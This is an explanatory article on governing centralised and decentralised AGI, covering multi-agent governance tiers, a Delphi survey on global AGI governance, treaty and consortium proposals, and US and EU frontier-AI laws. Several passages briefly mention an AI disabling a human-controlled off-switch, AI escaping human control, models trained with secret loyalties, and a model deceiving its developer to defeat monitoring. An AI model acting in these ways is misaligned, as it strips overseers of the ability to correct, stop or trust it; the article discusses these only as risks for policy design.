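# Governing centralised and decentralised AGI, and why rules for their interactions are hard to write into law

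## What centralised and decentralised AGI mean, and where the question came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of systems, that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can. Whether it exists yet depends on how strictly one reads that definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing for former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, Glenn (2026) described an early stage at which a system equals or surpasses people at diverse cognitive tasks, and noted that some people think AI has already reached it. He thought a further stage, at which a system rewrites its own code and keeps improving itself, could come in two to five years.

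AGI could be one system under a single authority, the products of a few large companies, or a very large number of programs with different owners and nobody in charge of them all. Legislators have to decide which of these they are governing, because somebody must be able to carry out the duties a law imposes and to halt a system when a regulator wants it halted.

Many of the systems at issue are AI agents, which are AI models with software that lets them plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, divides an agent into a model that does the planning, a layer of software (the "harness") that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, and further software that supplies tools and memory. A coding assistant that edits a file,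 runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, each able to affect what the others know or do. Two assistants that work for different employees and never exchange a message still form a multi-agent system if both edit the same calendar, because each acts on what the other has written. Such systems can produce emergent harm, which comes from the combined behaviour of several agents, none of which malfunctioned or broke a rule by itself. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of calls to a paid service. Each agent makes the calls its task requires, but the allowance runs out long before it resets, and every task stalls, including those of agents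 that made few calls.

### Who trains, holds, runs and stops a system

A centralised system is AI that one organisation or authority can inspect, change and stop as a whole, however many agents it contains. For example, a company running ten thousand agents on its own servers has a centralised system. A decentralised system is AI whose parts belong to different parties, or to none, so that no one can inspect, change or stop the whole. Two agents negotiating a price for rival firms form a system of this kind.

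Real arrangements often mix centralised and decentralised control, because there are at least four kinds of control over a model and different people can hold them. Whoever trains the model determines most of what it can do. Whoever holds its weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy or alter it. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run it. Whoever runs the model decides what tools and permissions an agent gets. Somebody may also be able to stop the model, but if it is open-weight and thousands of people have downloaded it, probably nobody can stop all the copies.

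OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, shows how an arrangement can be partly centralised and partly decentralised. Anyone may download the software and set up an agent that checks in for flights or deals with a company's customer-service system. Suppose many users connect their agents to the same commercial model. Training and control of the weights are centralised, since one company trained the model and holds its weights. Running the agents is split, because the model computes on the company's servers but the users choose the instructions and provide the passwords. Each user can switch off their own agent, and the company can refuse service to all of them at once, but the users can then connect the same software to a different company's model or to an open-weight one. A law addressed to the developer would cover the model but not the instructions. Covering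 the instructions would take a law addressed to the users, and enforcing it would require finding them.

The same mixture turns up among businesses, where separately owned agents can depend on quite concentrated technology. Reid and colleagues expect that agents from unrelated organisations will often rely on the same few commercial models, so they may share blind spots, and no participant will be able to tell unless an agreement compels disclosure.

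Public discussion of AGI tends to picture a single machine. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Gharbawi says it is more plausible that general ability will come from many specialised agents working together, which other writers call patchwork AGI. He argues mostly by analogy with ants, which build and navigate without a leader, and with neurons, none of which is intelligent on its own. He grants that the distributed software he cites lacks the agency and intentionality that general intelligence would need, so his post argues that AGI could emerge this way but does not establish how likely that is.

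The legal difficulties Gharbawi raises don't depend on that likelihood, since they also apply to less capable groups of agents. Tests that examine agents one at a time could miss ability that builds up gradually across a network. Attribution (establishing which agent, and which person or firm behind it, caused an outcome) gets harder when each part is harmless on its own. Gharbawi also sees distributed systems as resilient, because they have no single point of failure and other parts can make up for a broken one. That resilience also makes them harder for a regulator to shut down.

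### Three tiers of shared governance

An organisation's control over its agents depends a good deal on whose agents they meet. In work published on 10 August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

In what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets the agents' objectives and permissions, controls the channels through which they communicate, and can change or halt any of this on its own authority. An example is a company whose coding agents pass work to one another. Errors can still spread between agents, but the organisation is clearly responsible for dealing with them. When an outside vendor supplies or runs the model, Reid and colleagues treat vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent. This matters for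 the law because an organisation can have full authority over its system and still depend on a vendor's model.

Federated governance begins when several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under terms they all accept. The participants may write the terms together, as Reid and colleagues say 13 banks did in a 2025 trial that improved fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping customer data private. Or a platform may set the terms, as Amazon does for retailers whose software changes prices against competitors many times a day. Each organisation controls its own agents and cannot look inside anyone else's. The shared framework controls what passes between them, through a contractual layer (obligations, liability, disputes) and a technical layer (message formats, identity checks, monitoring). Similarly, a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators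 and two air traffic control systems, but is routine because an international body maintains a framework that both countries accept.

In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority. A firm may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all, so Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any counterparty could be hostile. A firm that still operates there can restrict its own agents so tightly that a bad encounter does little harm, or it can join voluntary standards and public registries that let strangers check one another's credentials. The second approach is called polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate within one domain. Its infrastructure is still largely immature.

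A firm has less control over its safeguards at each successive tier. For example, agents often misunderstand each other when they hand over work in free text, so a firm can require a form with named fields. Internally, the firm can impose the form itself. Among several firms, the shared framework has to enforce it, and two firms may still mean different things by a field labelled "deadline". On the open internet, a firm can make its own agents use the form and reject anything that doesn't fit, but it can't make strangers adopt it.

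Emergency stops follow the same pattern. An organisation can shut down everything it runs. A shared platform can have a circuit breaker that automatically halts or slows every participant when a measured quantity passes a set limit. In an open environment, each firm can limit its own agents, but nobody has the authority to shut down other firms' agents.

A firm can also misjudge which tier it is in. If it builds a service for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent that the firm does not govern and may never notice.

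The tiers are a working tool for organisations that deploy agents. They don't directly cover who trains a model, and Reid and colleagues leave out interactions between two consumers' agents. In mid-2026, the industry representatives they consulted were mostly running productivity assistants internally or tightly limited agents for customers, and rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion of agents reshaping public infrastructure is based on theory and not yet on observation at scale.

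### The survey that posed the question

The wording of the question, which puts centralised and decentralised AGI under one governing body, comes from the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). The Project, a futures research think tank founded in 1996, had first put 22 questions to 55 AI experts, and then took the issues they raised to a wider group of diplomats, lawyers, futurists and others. It did this partly because it feared that, without regulation, AGIs from many governments and corporations could rewrite their own code, interact, and give rise to superintelligences that people neither control nor understand.

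The method was a Delphi survey, in which participants see one another's arguments and can revise their answers. The questionnaire was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and participants could return to it as often as they liked. In total, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. The Millennium Project's later *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the number who assessed the proposals as 335, which is much closer to the number who signed in. The survey defined AGI narrowly, as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems, at least as well as people can.

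Most of the questions concerned a possible UN agency that would certify national licences for non-military AGI. Participants scored proposals on a scale up to 10, and the Project published the share who gave a 9 or 10. That share was 47% for the ability to govern both the centralised AGI of governments and corporations and the decentralised AGI that emerges from many developers. It was 39% for protocols on interactions between AGIs of different countries and corporations. In the same question, it was 66% for deterring AGI arms races.

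The proposal with the most support in the survey, at 75%, was that an AGI must not be able to turn off a human-controlled off-switch, whether its own or another AGI's, or otherwise prevent people from intervening. Part of this proposal is an interaction rule, meaning a legal rule about what AI systems may do to or with one another, or to people, rather than how a developer builds one system. The panel was much more willing to back an interaction rule that names a forbidden act than a general mandate to write protocols.

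One anonymous panellist doubted that the broader tasks were feasible. The panellist thought the idea of governing centralised and decentralised AGI would not scale well, and that the parameters of AGI interactions would be "difficult to institutionalize or put into law", but gave no reasons for either judgement.

Participants also rated the effectiveness of five models of global governance on a scale from very high to very low, with "50/50" in the middle.

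| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, firms, academics and others, working with narrow AI systems that carry out governance functions | 51% | 19% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to the UN's telecommunications and development bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 25% | 184 |
| AGI that no one owns, emerging from the interactions of many developers | 45% | 25% | 187 |
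| The most powerful AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

None of the five models is a clear winner. With about 180 answers to each question, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring rows. Participants rated each model separately, so one person could approve of several, and the shares in the first column add up to well over 100%. The clearest result is probably the opposition to supervised chip centres, the most centralised model.

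The rating for AGI that no one owns is hard to interpret because the question describes a way AGI might arise more than an institution for governing it. Some commenters read it as a forecast and wrote that this would happen anyway. One objected that there is no accountability without ownership. Another predicted a class division between many open AGIs that are individually powerless and some corporate or government AGIs that have a great deal of power.

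A panel like this one can identify considerations and show that interested people with varied backgrounds disagree, but it can't show what share of experts holds a view. The Project recruited through its own national groups and contacts, and people chose whether to take part. Three quarters of those who stated their gender were men, and about 3% of participants came from Africa. Participants could read each other's comments before scoring, so their answers are not independent. The ratings also can't establish what would work, since participants judged proposals rather than results. The survey came before the rapid improvement in agents that Reid and colleagues date from late 2024.

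According to the Millennium Project, its study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents, to ask Jerome Glenn, who heads the Project, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel reported in May 2025 and recommended an observatory to track AGI research, an international certification system, a UN framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. Glenn summarised these recommendations a year later, and none of them, as he described them, specifically addressed interactions between AGIs. He did tell the former presidents, however, that some people expect superintelligence to emerge from the interactions of millions of agents. He also passed on Bengio's regret that the UN's scientific panel on AI has no working group on AGI.

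On 15 August 2026 the Millennium Project (2026) released a 169-page volume that combines the expert interviews, the governance proposals and five scenarios for how AGI governance could unfold by 2035. The scenarios describe possible good and bad outcomes, but they don't test the 2023 ratings.

### Legal instruments, and five positions on their use

Lawmakers could put these proposals into law using several instruments, including rules, standards, licensing and liability. A rule specifies the required conduct in advance ("stop above 100 messages a second"). A standard ("take reasonable care") leaves a court or regulator to judge the conduct afterwards. Economists of law have studied when each costs less. Licensing forbids an activity without prior permission, and a government may tie it to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Liability makes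 a person or firm answer for harm after it occurs, usually by paying for it.

There are five competing positions on how to govern advanced AI. The first is to put the most advanced AI into a single project under public control. The second is to have governments supervise the few large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The third is to have many systems that no one controls. The fourth is to accept that agents have many owners and regulate the exchanges between those agents. The fifth is to rely on existing law and hold people and firms liable for what their systems do.

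## The case for one project under public control

The first of the five positions is that one project, answerable to a government or a group of governments, should build the most advanced AI. There would be one site to inspect and one set of weights to guard. The project could hold a model back for six months because of an odd test result without a domestic competitor releasing one first.

Interactions between systems would also be simpler, because one owner would have authority over all of them. In Reid and colleagues' example, agents use up a shared allowance of calls. A single owner could quickly give each agent a quota. If the agents belonged to different firms, somebody would have to define a fair share of calls, get every firm to accept it, and decide who pays when several agents together cause a stoppage but none is at fault. A single owner might still give a bad instruction, but could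 correct it without anyone else's consent.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that testing a finished model may come too late, since a system could improve rapidly during training. Somebody therefore has to watch the training and be able to abort it. They conclude that one centralised facility should do all advanced development, while states ban it everywhere else. Watching alone wouldn't require a single facility, because inspectors could work in several companies' data centres. A better reason for having one is that it would have no rivals to fall behind if it aborted an expensive training run, whereas a company's competitors may carry on.

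A project with a long lead over foreign rivals could also use that lead to go slowly. This is a central argument in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable once AI is speeding up its own development.

### Four legal forms

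The simplest way to create a single public project is for one government to merge the AI companies in its country. This needs no treaty, but it does not bind anyone in other countries. The other designs need agreement between states. MAGIC would be a treaty body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is a consortium in which governments invest and vote. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.

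The last design is a treaty that halts frontier training without starting a joint project. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of AI above an agreed amount of computation and negotiating towards an agency to enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much longer draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft's fifteen articles.

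| Design | Whom it binds | How others check compliance | What a defector faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| National merger | Companies under one government | The government oversees the project directly | National law, for a company; nothing, for a foreign state |
| MAGIC | Member states and, through them, cloud providers | Providers' records of training runs, checks between states, a directory of chips | Export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment |
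| Intelsat for AGI | Member states, and outsiders that want its benefits | Oversight of any large training run that the consortium approves | Exclusion from all AI-related trade |
| MIRI's treaty | The US, China and every state that joins them | Chips in supervised sites, inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Sanctions and, in the last resort, cyber or military attack |

MAGIC is partly modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Both can control access to their equipment because it is in one place. But Hausenloy and colleagues say no single country could replicate ITER, so ITER needs no ban on rivals. Several companies can already afford frontier training, so MAGIC would depend on states forbidding it. Member states would order cloud providers to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations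 (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure the size of a run. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring within each country, since providers already track the size of runs for business reasons. They don't address political feasibility or the legislation a ban would require.

Intelsat for AGI includes a draft treaty in plain English. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join as a non-founding member. The consortium would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP elsewhere only with the consortium's approval and oversight to verify that they weren't making the model able to automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed outside but respected the limit would receive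 part of the profits, access to some models, and promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

With 52% of the votes, the US could settle ordinary matters alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would require two thirds. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Intelsat, the satellite body. Under interim agreements in 1964, the US had 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from its partners. The US also agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 it accepted a cap of 40%. This is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes share control of a strategic technology and later give some of it up. However, the US needed other countries' consent for the system to work, because they had to build the ground stations or let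 Americans build them. An AGI project would need its partners' chips while it was being built up, but perhaps much less from them afterwards.

MIRI's draft treaty is far stricter. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the Intelsat for AGI limit. By a 2025 estimate, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, and US and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each one. Owners of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a supervised site. This arrangement had the most opposition of the five models in the Millennium Project's survey.

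The treaty would also restrict research, including research on decentralised training, because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, about a fifteenth of the computing power of one H100 could do what 16 H100s do now, and most home computers are more powerful than that.

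A state accused of a violation would have five days to respond. Penalties could include closer monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. States could attack a facility only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and would have to stop once the forbidden work stopped. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it didn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. The council that rules on violations would decide unanimously, and its first members would be the US and China. Unless an accused member has to abstain, either could block a finding against itself, and enforcement between the two would depend on what each was willing to do alone.

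Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its drafters are not well versed in international law. The halt might not permanently replace a single project, because Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting it could be creating a globally monitored development project.

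### Racing, security and power in a single Western project

The possible reactions of companies and rival states make the benefits of a merger look less certain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note updated in March 2025, examines what would change if Western AGI projects merged into one.

A single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments might be able to use regulation instead to restrain racing between separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

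Forethought considers it unclear how merging projects would affect the race with China. Combining the West's computing power could speed up the US and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder when a pause mattered most.

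The effect on information security is unclear too. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might come earlier, before its defences were ready. A large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attempt and would have a stronger motive. A government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it.

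Forethought is confident that merging AGI projects would concentrate power, but unsure by how much. A merger would remove the competitors who have both the expertise to expose malpractice and a reason to do it. The merged project would have less incentive to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also become more entangled with the US government, which would no longer have to divide its limited attention among several projects.

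Forethought concludes that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear. Its best guess is that a merger would be net bad because it would concentrate power, and it thinks getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs should reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without owning a project.

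This conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought estimates a less than 10% chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, and accepts that a higher figure could change its answer. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a worldwide halt. Forethought also doubts that merging Western projects would reduce the danger much, because China would speed up. A halt that included China would avoid this problem, if it held.

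### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme case of concentrated power a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. So could a moral code, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. A singleton can contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does.

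A singleton could solve coordination problems that separate powers may never solve. In an arms race, every state might prefer that all of them slow down, but none dares to slow down alone. A singleton could make them all slow down. Bostrom also hoped that a singleton set up before anyone gained a decisive technology could prevent the first to gain it from taking everything.

Bostrom pointed out that other states limit the damage a badly governed state can do. People can emigrate, inventions and ideas arrive from abroad, better-run competitors overtake it, and other states sometimes intervene. A bad singleton is feared because it would face none of these pressures and, with good enough surveillance, might last forever. Bostrom nevertheless thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

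Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AGI project could become a singleton. The project's board would decide whom or what the AGI obeys. If the AGI quickly led to much more capable systems, the project might be able to disarm other powers and stop anyone from building a rival. Forethought grants that this is speculative and depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. It considers a private company the least likely developer to get that far, because the company's government could monitor it and take it over. A government's own project would have no such authority above it. A consortium would have even more military and industrial power, and fewer potential adversaries.

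Public control seems to make a singleton more likely, yet Forethought still prefers a government project to a private one if the project might end up governing the world. Company boards were not designed to exercise political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore one. Forethought also prefers several democratic governments to one, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian, and it wants any agreement between them to expire so that they have to renegotiate.

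### Checks on a project without equals

The main objection to a single project is that nobody else would be powerful enough to check whoever controls it. A company that abuses its customers can lose them to a competitor, and a government can lose an election or provoke its neighbours. A project with far more capable AI than anyone else might face little threat from competitors, voters or other countries. Supporters of a single project propose dividing authority over it, sharing access to its models, or opening it to outside audit.

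Forethought's Intelsat for AGI proposes dividing authority over the project, mainly to stop the US from seizing it. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But a host government that controls a building might be able to disable the switch inside it, and the weights have to be decrypted somewhere for everyday use.

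The voting rules also protect the partners less than they seem to. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity, but would get no votes. If they bought all of it, and only voting equity counted, the US would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds threshold. Forethought's proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, which would prevent the US from acting alone. The draft treaty's voting clause mentions only the vote share, so the drafters would need to add the requirement for founders' consent.

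Shared access would limit the project's advantage over everyone else. In Forethought's version, the project would do only the basic training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. However, the project would share because of a policy, whereas a company in a competitive market shares to keep its customers. If the project became powerful enough, it could stop sharing. Giving more companies access to the models would also give thieves more places to attack.

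Outside auditors could examine what the project's systems can do and whom they serve. A particular worry is that someone could give a model a secret loyalty by training it to covertly serve one person or faction. Forethought thinks this would be easier to hide in a single project because fewer independent experts could detect it. Security rules would also make the auditors' work harder. Staff at MAGIC would work in separate compartments under non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences, and couldn't join similar projects after leaving. These rules would protect the weights but also deter the people most likely to report an abuse.

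Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by comparing their treaty with what would happen without it. They say that on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. This is a reasonable defence of a halt, since nobody can misuse a superintelligence that doesn't exist, although states would still gain powers to track chips and researchers. The defence doesn't apply to a project that builds superintelligence, because the project would give a small group the same control under a different owner.

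Forethought itself is undecided about how serious the objection is. In its 2026 proposal, it tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but lists concentration of power among its main hesitations when comparing it with well-regulated private development. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

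### Interactions that would remain

A single project would settle how its own systems interact, but most of the agents now in use would be outside it. MAGIC would leave narrow AI systems alone, and MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models. Firms could still connect agents built on those models, with nobody in charge of the whole system. Shared access, the check that spreads power most widely, would add more agents. If many companies adapt and sell the project's models, the resulting agents will have many owners. The project won't be able to settle disputes between them with an instruction, so interaction rules will be needed again.

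Even if the US and China each merged its own projects into one, each government could inspect and stop only its own systems. If an American system defending a power grid mistook a Chinese system's routine scan for an attack and retaliated, neither government could order both systems to stop. No court would have authority over both governments unless they had agreed to it. They would have to negotiate rules for their systems' interactions, though each has reason to hide what its systems can do.

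Forethought has suggested starting such negotiations when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The US would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work, and a month is very little time to draft rules that governments haven't already prepared. MIRI suggests starting earlier, with a smaller step towards a halt: a joint US-Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels between senior officials would follow. The commitment is an interaction rule, and the two governments would need it well before they agreed to limit training.

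## The case for supervising a few large developers

The second position leaves several companies in competition and puts legal duties on each of them. It needs no merger or treaty, because a legislature can regulate the companies that already exist. Most current law on advanced AI takes this form. The approach can also win legislators' support. An Illinois law of this kind passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

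The large developers are few and easy to find. Three American states apply their AI laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts only a handful of models above that level. Each comes from a company with an address, staff and revenue, so a regulator knows whom to question and fine. The laws also cover developers based elsewhere if people in those states can use their models.

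Competition also preserves the check that Forethought feared a merged project would lose, since rivals can expose a company's abuses. It makes the companies race one another, but supervision could reduce the racing by imposing the same precautions on all of them. A company loses less by spending a month on safety tests if its competitors have to do the same. The state laws don't yet require this, because none of them sets a minimum amount of testing.

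### How a company comes under the law

The usual test is a compute threshold, which the EU's AI Act sets at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set it at 10²⁶.

A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will exceed a legal compute threshold. The computation needed to train a language model is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (its adjustable weights) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would just come under the state laws. A model a tenth of that size, trained on the same text, would come under the EU's rules but not the states'. The state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold simply by training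 in stages.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and computation is only a proxy for that. But the figure is available before training starts, whereas tests of ability come afterwards and leave more room for argument. The proxy gets less accurate over time, even if nobody tries to evade it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, abilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP today will take only about 10²⁵ in two years. The state laws would then miss new models as capable as those they cover now. Meanwhile, higher spending will push more models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would give supervisors much more work.

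Legislators have foreseen some of this. According to the copy of the law in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this, which the law calls "external verifiability". The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU threshold itself and can designate a model that falls below it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose the risks the Act is concerned with.

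The three states add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $100 million that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but would be exempt from the heavier duties. California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left those risks to future legislation.

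### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose one company trains a model, a software firm builds a booking agent on it, and an airline uses the agent. The first company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the airline is a deployer.

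The model's provider must give the software firm documentation on what the model can and can't do. The software firm and the airline have substantial duties mainly if the system is "high-risk", such as one that screens job applicants, and most of those duties don't apply yet. A firm that alters someone else's model can become a provider of that model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this usually happens when the alteration uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

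These roles follow a single supply chain from the model to its user. If the airline's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent from another supply chain, the Act gives the firms in one chain no role in relation to those in the other.

The American state laws are narrower because their main duties fall only on developers. Under New York's law, a company that only uses, hosts or builds on another company's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The booking firm and the airline would have no duties under that law, even though they choose the agent's instructions and permissions.

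### From testing to penalties

Once a model reaches the EU threshold, its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks it finds, and protect the model against theft. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

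The American states leave more to the developer. They require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what it does then, how it protects the weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and precautions, but Illinois can fine it for failing to comply with its own framework. A company whose framework promises to delay a dangerous model would therefore break the law by releasing that model on schedule, while one that promised only a meeting of senior staff could comply by holding the meeting.

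A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. After release, it must report critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and deception by a model that defeats its developer's monitoring and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for these reports and California allows 15 days, but all three require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

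Illinois has the only AI law in the US that requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

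Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. The statute supports a more modest reading, because the auditor assesses whether the developer has followed the rules on frameworks, disclosures and internal controls. A developer could follow a weak framework and still pass.

California's second law, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors, called "independent verification organizations", but does not require developers to hire one (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A press release from the California State Senate calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework".

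The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both keep their promises while testing for different things.

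| Instrument and start | Who has duties | Main duties | Outside audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation; above the threshold, testing, risk reduction, security and prompt incident reports | Not in the Act; the Code of Practice usually calls for outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
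| California SB 53; January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | None | $1 million |
| California SB 813; January 2027, with criteria due by 2028 | The state agency and the auditors it designates | Criteria for auditors; yearly reports by auditors | Voluntary | None for developers |
| New York RAISE Act; 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Registration, framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
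| Illinois SB 315; 1 January 2027, with frameworks from 2028 | As in SB 53 | Registration, framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord; 29 September 2026 | Six signatories | Internal controls, a checking team, a board committee | An auditor or evaluator for each company | None |

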